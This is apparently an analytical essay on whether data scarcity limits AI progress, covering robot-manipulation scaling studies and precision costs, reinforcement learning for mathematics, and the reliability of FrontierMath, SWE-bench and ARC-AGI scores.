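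A more convincing reply comes from robots that do delicate work without touch sensors. In 2023, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere trained ALOHA, a pair of cheap robot arms, to slot a battery into place and open a small condiment cup. The arms succeeded 80% to 90% of the time after about ten minutes of demonstrations per task. They relied on cameras, although the difference between an arm's commanded and actual positions gives some indication of force. So some tasks that look fiddly can be done without a sense of touch. The result covers only a few tasks in fixed surroundings, and is weaker evidence about tasks like finding one shirt by feel in a packed bag.

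Developers have also started adding the missing sense of touch. In October 2025 Figure presented a robot and said its fingertips could detect a weight of three grams. According to Playtech's *Un robot umanoid de la Figure AI răspunde provocării lui Elon Musk*, when Musk complained that humanoid demonstrations were staged, Figure's head answered in November 2026 with a 41-second film of a robot picking up an apple after somebody had moved the table. But an apple is firm and easy to see, so the film has almost no bearing on Brooks's argument.

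### Where the data could come from

Teleoperation gives an exact record of a robot's movements, but it is slow, because eight hours of work produce only eight hours of data. At $20 an hour, 100,000 years of teleoperation would cost about $17.5 billion in wages, before the cost of robots, supervision and failed attempts. Tesla expects to make about $20 billion of capital investments in 2026, according to *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026). The wage bill would be enormous for a research group, but a very large company could pay it over several years if it believed the result would be a general-purpose robot.

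The equipment has become much cheaper. According to *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, a post on a robotics blog, a single research arm used to cost about $30,000, while a complete mobile ALOHA kit with four arms costs slightly more than that.

Wearable and hand-held devices collect data without the robot. One well-known design, the Universal Manipulation Interface, is a hand-held gripper that a person uses to pick things up while a camera records the movements for a robot to copy later. This makes it practical to collect data in hundreds of real kitchens. Some devices also record part of what Brooks says is missing. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) fixed a robot hand with touch sensors to a glove, about ten centimetres from the wearer's own hand, so that the wearer moves both together and feels some of the force on the robot's joints.

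Existing video is the largest source by far. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, a third of his target, and plenty of it shows people cooking or folding laundry. But it is very difficult to work out precise three-dimensional finger movements from flat images, and he does not expect a solution soon.

| Source | Cost | Fidelity | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | An hour's wages and the use of a robot for every hour of data | Exact motor positions, usually little touch | Limited by where the robots are |
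| Wearable and hand-held devices | An hour's wages, but cheaper equipment | Good hand movements, sometimes force | High, since people can take them anywhere |
| Human video | Very low if the footage exists | No motor commands or forces, and uncertain positions | Very high |
| Working robots | Customers may cover it | Exact record of real actions and their results | Low, because each robot does the job it was sold for |

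No data source is good on every measure, and developers increasingly mix them. A system can learn what tasks look like from video, how hands move from wearable devices, and how its own motors respond from a smaller amount of robot data. Simulation can add practice at almost no cost, but it remains unreliable for teaching robots to handle objects because of the simulation gap.

### Robots that pay for their own training

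Goldberg's remedy is to sell robots before they are general-purpose. He would start with jobs in which the objects vary but the task and surroundings hardly change, and combine machine learning with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering. Engineers divide the job into modules, such as finding an object, planning a path for the arm and controlling the motors, and use geometry and physics wherever those are reliable. They can test each module separately and replace it when a learned version does better.

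Once a robot is reliable enough to sell, it records data while it works. The data improve its performance and help it learn a related skill, which lets it do another job. Goldberg calls this a data flywheel and cites Waymo as an example.

His other example is Ambi, whose machines sorted more than 100 million packages over four years. Dividing 22 years by 100 million gives about seven seconds per package, or roughly 500 an hour. Goldberg says the machines drop a package a few times an hour and people step in when that happens. Three drops an hour would be a success rate of about 99.4%, between two and three nines. A warehouse can tolerate that rate because a worker can pick up the dropped package, but a taxi that crashed on 0.6% of its trips would quickly be taken off the road.

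This let Ambi earn money and collect data so early, and many messy jobs have the same advantage over driving. The order in which robots take over jobs may therefore depend more on how serious a mistake would be than on how structured the job is.

The weak point is the step from one skill to the next. Ambi has used its data to move from sorting packages to stacking them, which Goldberg says is a very different task, but both involve boxes in a warehouse. Changing a duvet cover is far removed from either, and each step in between needs a customer willing to pay for a robot that can do only that much. A single successful business also accumulates data slowly. Ambi has 22 years of data, and at its rate of 5.5 years of data annually, it would take about 18,000 years to reach Goldberg's target alone.

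Tesla is taking the opposite approach by building the general robot first and paying for its practice. If each robot cost $50,000, the 20,000 in the Academy would cost $1 billion. Tesla can choose what they practise, which allows more variety than any warehouse can offer, but the investment brings in no revenue if the robots learn slowly.

### Will data solve robotics?

Goldberg also moderated a debate on this question at a robotics conference in Atlanta in May 2025. The participants summarized it in *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025), published alongside his editorial. The arguments below come from *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, an account by MIT CSAIL, where several of the speakers work.

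Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake of MIT argued for training robots on data. Rus said that physics gives clean models of controlled environments, but the models' assumptions fail outside those environments, and no equation describes folding laundry. In her lab, volunteers chop vegetables and pour liquids while sensors record their movements, gaze and fingertip pressure. Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As his team added demonstrations from more tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers previously had to program by hand.

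Aude Billard of EPFL in Switzerland replied that robotics is unlike language or vision, because real data is scarce, simulation is limited and tasks vary endlessly. She expects systems trained on ever more data, with no underlying structure, to be brittle. Frank Park of Seoul National University argued that a robot shouldn't have to rediscover the laws of motion and force from examples. Leslie Kaelbling, also of MIT, worried about safety, since a system that nobody understands may work well until it suddenly fails.

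Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech wanted both data and models. He described robots trained only on raw data that struggled with unusual cases a physics-based model could have predicted.

The two sides are closer than the debate's title suggests. Rus's sensors record the forces that Brooks says are missing, and Tedrake agreed that robots will need touch and that large language models alone are not enough. Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually overtake hand-built engineering. Most of the disagreement is about how long that will take, and estimates vary widely. Jensen Huang, the head of chipmaker Nvidia, said in March 2025 that general-purpose humanoids were a few years away. In the interview that The Robot Report republished, Goldberg said they would not arrive within ten years, and even Tedrake, who was arguing for data, said that solving robotics might take decades.

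Tedrake's apple example is the most useful evidence from the debate because, if Billard's objection is right, such recoveries will stop when the situation becomes too unfamiliar. To test that, developers would need to train a robot in some homes and test it in others, since more examples with apples can't settle the question.

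## Trained robots in unfamiliar homes

Several research groups have trained robots in some rooms and tested them in others. Their results suggest that, for simple tidying, the variety of homes is a much smaller obstacle than Goldberg's figure of 100,000 years implies. Precision is a separate problem that more data alone may not solve.

### From pictures and words to movements

Many of the newest general-purpose robots run on a vision-language-action model. Developers build one by taking a neural network that has learned from web images and text to describe pictures and answer questions about them, then training it further on recordings of robots at work. The finished model takes in camera images, the robot's joint positions and an instruction such as "put away the dishes", and outputs movements.

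Developers can convert robot movements into tokens, as they do with text, so a model can predict the next movement the same way it predicts the next word. Most of the robot training is imitation learning.

Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe a model of this kind from Physical Intelligence. It controls a wheeled robot with two arms, and it works in two steps. If the instruction is "clean the bedroom", the model first names a smaller task, such as "pick up the pillow". It then generates a short run of movements for that task, starting from random numbers and refining them ten times. If o is what the robot observes, l is the instruction, s is the smaller task and a is the run of movements, then:

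p(a, s | o, l) = p(s | o, l) × p(a | o, s)

The first factor covers what to do next and the second covers how to move. Each can learn from data that would be of little use to the other. A photograph of a kitchen contains no movements, but it can help the model decide what to pick up. A recording of an arm bolted to a laboratory table can help with grasping, even if the laboratory never recorded a robot cleaning a bedroom.

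But web knowledge was not enough for the first step. When the researchers used GPT-4, an OpenAI model with no robot training, to choose the smaller tasks, the robot did worse than with any other arrangement they tried.

### Counting rooms instead of hours

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, found the first clear power law for robots in new surroundings. They studied one task at a time, using a simpler system that had a pretrained vision network but no language. In the first task, a robot arm picked up a bottle, poured water into a mug and put the bottle on a coaster. In the second, it placed a computer mouse facing forward on a mouse pad.

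People recorded the demonstrations with hand-held grippers in 32 places. In each place, they used a different bottle or mouse and repeated the task 120 times. The researchers trained separate versions on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 of these places, then tested each version in eight new places with new objects. A tester awarded up to three points for each step of the task. A random draw decided which version ran next, making it harder for the tester to favour one.

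If S is the share of the available points that the robot earned and M is the number of training places, the shortfall followed:

1 - S = β × M^α

Here β and α are constants fitted to the results, and α is negative. For the mouse task, the score with 32 places was 0.933, and the researchers predicted that reaching 0.99 would take 1,191 places. About 37 times as many places would therefore cut the gap to a perfect score from 0.067 to 0.01. That implies an α of roughly -0.5, so halving the gap takes about four times as many places. The long-tail formula gives the same rate at a = 2, although it counts examples instead of places.

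Collecting more demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. With 32 places, performance levelled off at about 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 per place. The researchers then tried this approach on two new tasks, for which four people collected all the data in one afternoon. In new places, the robot succeeded at folding towels 87.5% of the time and at unplugging chargers 90% of the time. On the original tasks, it succeeded 85% of the time at pouring and 92.5% of the time with the mouse.

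At that pace, the same four people could cover 1,191 places in fewer than forty afternoons, if they could find that many. Collecting the missing data for one simple task would therefore take modest effort. But the prediction extends a curve fitted to six points far beyond the largest number of places tested. A score of 0.99 also includes partial credit, so it isn't the same as succeeding 99% of the time.

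The robots learned from few demonstrations, but they also relied heavily on pretraining. The pouring robot scored 0.90 with a vision network pretrained on images, and 0.03 when the researchers trained the same network from scratch on the robot data alone.

In *Choose What to Manipulate*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran a similar study with up to 16 kinds of object in cluttered scenes. They also found that new kinds of object helped more than extra demonstrations, but curves that level off fitted their results better than a power law. That would mean that adding variety eventually brings almost no further improvement. However, their curves had only five points each, too few to show where they level off, and any score that cannot exceed 100% has to level off somewhere.

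The evidence for even the basic pattern comes from a handful of tasks. In *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation*, a survey of the field, Song, Chen and colleagues (2025) say that robot learning still has no scaling law as reliable as those for language and vision. They attribute this to the high cost of physical data and the limits of simulation.

### Tests in real homes

Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 on about 400 hours of recordings from wheeled robots doing housework in about 100 homes. Black and colleagues tested it in three homes that were not in the training data. The robot had to put items in a drawer, dishes in a sink and clothes in a laundry basket. The researchers averaged the results of ten trials for each task in each home.

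The researchers report that the robot succeeded consistently in all three homes. But their score was roughly the share of steps the robot completed, which is more generous than a success rate. A robot that always left one plate in four on the counter would score about 75% without ever finishing the job.

To measure the effect of variety, the researchers trained versions on 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations and tested them in mock kitchens and bedrooms. Every version was trained on the same number of distinct samples, so differences in the amount of data cannot explain the results. Scores generally rose with the number of locations. On these tasks, the version trained on 104 locations did about as well in the unfamiliar test rooms as a version trained in those rooms.

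Four hundred hours is less than 17 days, a tiny fraction of Goldberg's target and close to the 500 hours of American driving that Wayve used to adapt its British system. In both cases, a fairly small amount of local data was enough because the system had already learned a great deal from other data. For π0.5, 97.6% of the examples in the first stage of training came from sources other than wheeled robots doing housework.

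Physical Intelligence left out these other sources one at a time to test how much each contributed. The robot had to pick up an object that a person named and put it in the right place.

| Training data | Success with new objects of familiar kinds | Success with unfamiliar kinds of object |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83% | 94% |
| Without web images and text | 82% | 74% |
| Without laboratory recordings of other robots | 67% | 49% |
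| Without recordings of fixed arms in other homes | 57% | 31% |

Recordings from the fixed arms mattered most, even though these arms could not move around a room. They were lighter and easier to carry than the wheeled robots, so the company could take them to a wider range of homes. Web data mattered only for unfamiliar kinds of object, which makes sense if it mainly helps the model identify objects. Oddly, the full model did better with unfamiliar kinds than with familiar ones, though the two sets of objects may not have been equally difficult.

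This is good evidence against one version of the data-scarcity argument. Recordings of exactly the right robot doing the right job were scarce, but other data made up for much of the shortage. The full model, which was not trained on data from the mock rooms, did significantly better in them than a version trained on data from those rooms without the other sources.

The robot still had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and stiff cabinets. Sometimes its arm blocked its view of the spill it was supposed to wipe, and sometimes it opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away. Training in more homes would probably help with the handles, but the repeated opening and closing looks more like a memory problem, since the model keeps little record of what it has just done.

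### What precision costs

Almost all of these tasks require little precision. A plate can land anywhere in the sink, and a robot can unplug a charger with an imprecise grip. Plugging the charger back in requires much more precision, because the prongs have to line up with the holes.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, measured how much data this kind of accuracy takes. In simulation, they trained a robot arm to insert a square peg into a hole, and varied the clearance between them from 4 to 10 millimetres. They also tested stacking and rolling a ball at a target, and trained more than 100 models in all. For a fixed success rate, the number of demonstrations N followed:

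ln N = m / (P - c) + n

P is the clearance, and m, n and c are fitted constants. As P approaches c, the fraction grows without limit, so no amount of data would let the robot work at a clearance of c or less.

For a 50% success rate at inserting the peg, m was 8.59 and c was 2.35 millimetres. Halving the clearance from 10 to 5 millimetres therefore multiplies the data needed by:

exp(8.59 / 2.65 - 8.59 / 7.65) ≈ 8

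Reducing the error from 5 to 4 millimetres multiplies the data needed by another 7, and reducing it from 4 to 3 would multiply the data by about 3,000. Under a power law, each halving of the error would multiply the data by the same factor. Higher success rates make the problem worse, because m rises to 28.62 at a 90% success rate.

These multiples are rough, especially near the limit. The researchers extrapolated some of the data requirements, and nobody tested a clearance of 3 millimetres. They also fitted a curve of success rate against data for each clearance, and those curves imply that going from 5 to 4 millimetres only about doubles the data needed. The claim that greater precision takes steadily more data is much better supported than any particular multiple.

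The limit c also depends on the equipment and the demonstrations:

| Training set-up for the peg | Limit c |
|---|---|
| Standard | 2.35 mm |
| No camera on the robot's wrist | 3.85 mm |
| More direct demonstrations | 1.27 mm |
| Less variety in the objects and their positions | 1.00 mm |

The standard demonstrations came from a program that made two extra corrections at the mouth of the hole and succeeded 98% of the time at a clearance of 5 millimetres. A program that went straight in succeeded only about half the time, but its successful attempts made better training data, a difference that hours of recording don't measure. The data was probably better because similar camera images were less often followed by different movements.

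Xu and colleagues' results suggest that variety and precision conflict, since reducing the variety more than halved the limit. They describe the two as largely independent goals. A factory can use the same peg and fixture every day, but a household robot has to handle whatever plugs and sockets the owner has, so it needs to cope with variety and be precise at the same time.

### One demonstration and a sense of force

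A robot can also do without such accuracy. Someone unlocking a door in the dark slides the key around until it drops into the hole, then turns it until it stops. Li and Brock built a robot that works in much the same way and needs only one full demonstration (*From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, 2026).

Their method relies on what they call environmental constraints, which are features such as surfaces, hinges and slots that limit how something can move. It has four stages:

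1. A person guides the robot's arm through the task once. Software divides the recording into phases, using the forces, the speed of the arm and the opening and closing of the gripper.
2. The robot repeats the movement and pushes gently in other directions. This shows whether each phase involves sliding over a surface, moving in a straight line or turning around an axis.
3. If the robot later fails, a person demonstrates a correction, which becomes an extra step.
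4. When it does the task, the robot follows the constraints by feel. It turns a handle until something gives way, for example, instead of turning it by a recorded angle.

Li and Brock showed a robot how to solve one insertion puzzle, then tested it on that puzzle and two others with different internal shapes. It solved each puzzle ten times out of ten. Four neural networks trained to copy 30 demonstrations never completed any of the puzzles, although the best one got the piece into the top of the first puzzle six times in ten.

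The robot also opened latches in 39 of 40 attempts, after one extra demonstration of how to grasp each new latch. It turned the key in a door lock it had been shown in all 20 attempts. It failed all 20 attempts on a second lock, because that lock looked different and was higher up. After one correction from a person, it succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts, and after a second correction it succeeded in all 20.

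These results contradict the precision law less than they seem to. Xu and colleagues studied robots that copy movements using cameras and the arm's position, without measuring force. Li and Brock's robot has a force sensor in its wrist and searches for the hole in a spiral, so it can start well off target. The law may therefore be right about copying from images and still greatly overestimate the data needed for a precise task. This also supports Brooks's view that developers are neglecting an important signal, although the sensor here was in the wrist, not the fingertips.

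The results are barely relevant to the law for new rooms. Li and Brock fixed the locks and puzzle boards in place, put stickers on objects so the camera could recognise them, and in several tasks started with the part already in the gripper. They also set the force limits by hand and assumed that the software had divided the demonstration correctly. A single demonstration was enough because engineers had already supplied general knowledge of how hinges, slots and surfaces behave.

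That knowledge applies to many household objects, so it is an efficient substitute for data. It would not help a robot decide which cupboard the plates belong in. A combined system could use a vision-language-action model to choose the cupboard and a force-based method to handle the latch.

### Do trained robots only interpolate?

A common criticism of trained robots is that they interpolate, meaning they handle situations that lie between their examples but fail outside them. The puzzle experiment is weak evidence for this, because the four networks could not complete even the puzzle they had trained on. Thirty demonstrations may have been too few.

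A fifth method in the same experiment lined the robot up with the puzzle and replayed a single recorded movement. It completed the familiar puzzle nine times in ten and never completed the others. It clearly failed to go beyond the example, but it was designed to replay a movement, so the failure is weak evidence about neural networks.

Wu and colleagues offer better evidence. They trained 20 versions of their system on different sets of eight objects. In throwing away rubbish, which comes in many shapes, the versions trained on a wide range of shapes did much better with new objects. The choice of training objects mattered far less for fetching drinks, whose containers are more alike. We would expect this if the robot handles a new object by its resemblance to familiar ones.

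Interpolation of this kind is consistent with the scaling results and may explain them. Each additional kitchen in the training data makes it less likely that a new kitchen will be very different from all the others. Homes in one country also have a lot in common, so a hundred of them may cover most of what a robot encounters while tidying.

Lin and colleagues tested robots in new places and with new objects, but always on a task the robot had practised. This limits what the power laws can predict, because a thousand recordings of people pouring water would not teach a robot to iron. The researchers did not study new tasks because they thought it would take data from thousands of tasks.

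Physical Intelligence claims some progress on this with its 2026 model, π0.7. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the company designed the model to recombine skills from its training and describes the results as early signs of "compositional generalization". If a robot that has learned to open drawers and wipe tables can wipe out a drawer without a demonstration, developers will need far fewer recordings than there are household tasks. The robot would still need each component skill, so it could not do a task that involves a wholly new movement.

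### From dozens of trials to months of use

A 90% success rate is only the first of Karpathy's nines. A robot doing twenty jobs a day at that rate would fail at about two of them.

Even the 90% success rate for unplugging chargers is uncertain. Lin and colleagues ran 40 trials, and 36 successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 77% to 96%. The real range is probably wider, because five trials in the same room have a lot in common.

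The trials were also short. Most of those in real homes lasted two to five minutes, and the longest jobs that Black and colleagues describe took 10 to 15 minutes. A useful household robot would have to work unsupervised for hours, and its mistakes could accumulate. For example, a drawer left open could get in the way during the next job. The canteen robot that ran for seven days is better evidence of endurance, but it repeated one kind of movement all week.

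In November 2025, Physical Intelligence presented π\*0.6, which uses reinforcement learning on real tasks to make the robot succeed more often and get more work done. This should also help with compounding errors.

Rare accidents are much harder to measure. Suppose a robot causes a dangerous accident, such as knocking a pan of hot oil off the stove, once in every 10,000 jobs. A test of 30 jobs would have a 0.3% chance of revealing the problem. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than that, the robot would have to do about 30,000 jobs without such an accident. At five minutes per job, this would take 2,500 hours, or about a month of eight-hour days for ten robots. That is far less testing than RAND's 275 million miles, so proving safety need not delay household robots for as long as it has delayed cars, provided the accidents in question are not as rare as deaths on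 the road.

Such a test is needed because π0.5 sends its movement commands straight to the motors, with no separate software to detect collisions. Developers could add that software, or limit the force of the arms, without collecting more training data.

The people who built these robots also designed and scored the tests. Wu and colleagues are a partial exception, because they also trained and tested other groups' publicly available models on tasks that Wu and colleagues had designed. OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter vision-language-action model, scored between 23% and 48%, and an improved version scored between 37% and 60%. Wu and colleagues' own system scored between 88% and 95%. They had an interest in that result, and they chose cluttered scenes that suited their method, in which software marks the target object with a box. Still, the low scores give reason to doubt that a model will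 do as well in an unfamiliar home as it did in its developers' tests.

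## Mathematics, programming and unfamiliar puzzles

In 2025, Waymo was still carrying passengers in only a handful of American cities, and the best household robots could clear a few dishes in an unfamiliar kitchen. Language models, meanwhile, were doing well in contests that are too hard for almost everyone. In July, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. In September, an OpenAI system solved all twelve problems at the world finals of the main programming contest for university students, where the best human team solved eleven.

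This counts against the claim that driving is a "low bar". If all tasks could be ranked on one scale of difficulty, with driving near the bottom, methods that had not yet mastered driving should not have won gold medals in mathematics. Bouchard could fairly answer that contest problems are short and self-contained and have right answers, while a working mathematician also has to decide what is worth proving. The medals therefore undermine the ranking behind Bouchard's prediction that science as an occupation is further off than driving, but they don't refute the prediction itself.

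### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec described this reversal in 1988. He wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, and difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. The usual explanation of Moravec's paradox is that natural selection has refined sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years. Both work mostly unconsciously, so people don't notice how complex they are. Algebra is only a few thousand years old, and people find it hard because their brains never adapted to it.

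Evolution can't be the whole explanation, though. Recognising a face is an ancient skill that takes people no effort, yet computers matched people on standard tests of it in the mid-2010s, after companies had collected millions of labelled photographs. Whether a skill leaves records seems to matter as well as how old it is. Mathematicians and programmers do much of their work in writing, so it leaves records that an action like catching a falling cup doesn't.

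The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If physical skills are hard because they are ancient and complex, they may stay hard for a long time. If they are hard because nobody has recorded them, progress depends on who will pay to record them. The robots that learned to fold towels from one afternoon's demonstrations are evidence for the second explanation, and the trouble robots have with precise work is evidence for the first.

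### How a model practises mathematics

Pretraining gives a language model a good start in mathematics and programming, since the internet is full of textbooks, worked solutions and public code. The model can then practise on problems whose solutions can be checked, with a reward based on the result. For a mathematics problem, the reward can be as simple as the one in *Writing-Zero* (2025), which is 1 if the model's answer is equivalent to the correct one and -1 otherwise.

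Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, describe a small version of this training in detail. They started with Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with four billion parameters, and 5,000 competition problems with known answers. The loop ran as follows:

1. The model attempts 1,024 problems. It writes one solution to each, choosing its words partly at random, and puts the final answer in a box.
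2. A simple rule compares the boxed answer with the known one. The reward r is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.
3. A second network, called the critic, estimates the model's chance of success, v. The difference A = r - v measures how much better or worse the attempt went than expected. If the critic gave the model a 20% chance, a right answer has an A of 0.8 and a wrong one has an A of -0.2.
4. Training makes each token of a solution more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative.
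5. The adjusted model attempts the next 1,024 problems, and the critic also learns from the results.

In step 4, let ρ be a token's new probability divided by its old one. Training tries to raise the average of:

min(ρA, clip(ρ) × A)

Here clip(ρ) limits ρ to the range 0.8 to 1.2. Once a token in a successful solution has become 20% more likely, raising its probability further doesn't increase the objective in that round. This prevents a few lucky answers from distorting the model.

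Sixty rounds, about 61,000 attempts in total, took roughly three hours on one machine with eight graphics processors. The model's score rose from 71.6% to 79.8% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and from 7.7% to 14.3% on the AIME, a much harder American competition. Nobody had to write a worked solution, whereas a person had to demonstrate every example for the pouring robot.

If the model always fails, A falls to 0 and training has nothing to reinforce, so pretraining first has to make the model good enough to solve the problems at least occasionally.

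A reward based on the final answer also gives full marks to a bad argument that happens to reach the right number. Proof assistants such as Lean avoid this problem. The mathematician or the model writes the proof in a formal language, and a computer checks each step. Software tests fall somewhere in between, since they run the program and check what it does, but only in the cases they cover.

When human-written problems run out, a model can produce more. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests machine reasoning, describes a loop in which a model invents tasks, solves them, checks the solutions with a reliable program and trains on the reasoning behind them. According to the paper, this can scale to millions of tasks. The loop is much like the self-play through which AlphaZero learned chess, except that somebody has to build a checker for each new field, which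 the paper calls expensive.

### FrontierMath

The steepest measured rise in AI mathematics scores is on FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished problems by expert mathematicians. Its easier tiers range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the hardest problems take a specialist several days. The model must submit a short program that returns the answer, so marking is automatic.

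| Date | Model | Score on Tier 4 | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best at launch | About 5% | Original set |
| Later in 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original set |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original set |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected set |

The first and last scores come from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and the others from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the last score as 98%. Epoch AI has published two of the 43 corrected problems and kept 41 private, so 97.6% would be 40 out of 41.

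In May 2026, Epoch AI warned in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The June update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7.

Some of the rise could therefore come from better marking, since a model that solves a faulty problem correctly may get no credit. To put a limit on this effect, suppose all 19 faulty problems were among the 48 private ones and no correct solution to them ever counted. GPT-5.4 Pro's 18 successes would then be out of 29 sound problems, or 62%, and the first score of 5% would be about 8%. Even on that extreme assumption, scores would still have risen from about 8% to 98% in 14 months.

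Leaked answers could also have inflated the scores. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the original 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI couldn't see, which is the opposite of what leaked answers would produce, though the difference is not statistically significant. Astra missed only one problem, so it must also have solved most of the problems OpenAI had not seen, unless Epoch AI has since given OpenAI nearly all of them.

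Mathematics still has problems that are hard for AI systems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) uses 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A system had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, on a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two, or 3%, which is remarkable because people had solved none of them when the test began. But perfectly checkable rewards were not enough for it to solve the other 66.

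### Flawed tests of programming

Scores in programming are harder to trust. SWE-bench Verified, for years the most quoted test, consists of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from public software projects. A system proposes a change to the code, which is then checked with the project's own software tests. *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, an article in The Decoder, describes an audit OpenAI published in February 2026 of 138 problems that its models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, about 82 or one in six of the whole set, had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that some of the benchmark's problems had been in the training data of leading models.

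Bad tests lower scores and leaked problems raise them, so a model that scores 80% could be much better or much worse than that on new code.

The audit also matters for training, because the tests used to grade a model can also be used to reward it. If a test rejects correct programs, training on it teaches the model to avoid them. AlphaZero never had this problem, since the rules of chess contain no mistakes. Some tasks can therefore be checked more reliably than others, and programming can be checked less reliably than mathematics.

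### Is this just more evidence for data?

People who believe the data-scarcity argument would expect fast progress in mathematics and programming, because both have abundant text and answers that are easy to check. This is why Reed made an exception for programming. *ARC-AGI-3* similarly holds that current reasoning models can automate a field if pretraining covered enough of it and a program can check exactly whether their answers are right.

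The reply is probably correct about why mathematics came early, but it replaces Bouchard's argument, which was based on how hard the work is for people, with one based on records and feedback. A forecaster who accepts the reply can no longer say that a job must be further off than driving because it is messier. The forecaster has to show that the job lacks both records and easily obtained feedback, and some messy jobs have plenty of one or the other.

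The data-scarcity argument can also become circular. If every success is taken to show that there was enough data after all, no result could count against the argument. A fair test needs tasks for which somebody has made sure in advance that the training data won't help.

### Puzzles made to be unfamiliar

François Chollet, a machine-learning researcher, published such a test, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised solutions don't help.

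The test follows from Chollet's view that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it by giving the system enough practice. By this measure, AlphaZero learned chess poorly even though it played superbly, since it needed 44 million games. AGI would be a system that can learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. Chollet's measure is close to what engineers call sample efficiency, but he treats it as the definition of intelligence rather than one useful property among several.

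For years the results supported him. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's summary that language models went from 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020 to 5% in 2024, while improving enormously at nearly everything else. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) still described the test as unbeaten as of 5 December 2024. Fifteen days later, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public example puzzles, but not on the private ones used for scoring.

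ARC-AGI-2, a harder version, came out in March 2025. The best score reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) was 3.0%, which the paper treats as noise. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4%.

The third version consists of small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few keys and a pointer, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. Later levels combine what the earlier ones teach. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make the games unlike existing ones. They also made the private games, which are used for official scoring, different from the 25 public ones.

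If a person needs h actions to finish a level and the system needs a, the system's score for the level is:

(h / a)²

A system that takes ten times as many actions as the person therefore scores 1%. The ratio can't exceed 1.15, so a shortcut on one level can't make up for failures elsewhere. In a game with five levels, the first counts for one fifteenth of the score and the last for five fifteenths.

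When the test came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the figures first published, which had Gemini 3.1 Pro ahead at 0.37%. The models scored low mostly because they failed to finish levels, not because they finished them slowly. The testers stop a system after about five times the human number of actions, so any level it finishes earns at least about 4%. A system would score 0.5% if it finished only the first level in one game out of thirteen, as efficiently as a human.

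Scores then rose quickly. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the same kind of minimal test software. Chollet had said in March that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, as Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported.

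People often compare these scores with a human score of 100%, which means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from records of human play that the average tester scored 48%. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, but the ARC Prize Foundation's own rule allows a game to be included even if many people fail it.

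### Why the same model also scored 99.9%

On the day Astra came out, ARC Prize published a second score for it, 99.9%. The two runs differed in the harness, the software that connects a model to the games and controls what it remembers. The standard harness is the same for all models and passes on only the notes a model writes. The other harness used OpenAI's own memory features, which kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarised the record when it grew too long.

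OpenAI had argued for these features in July. The harness used at the time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. With both problems fixed, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. News reports compared this with Opus 5's 30.2%, but that score was on the harder private games.

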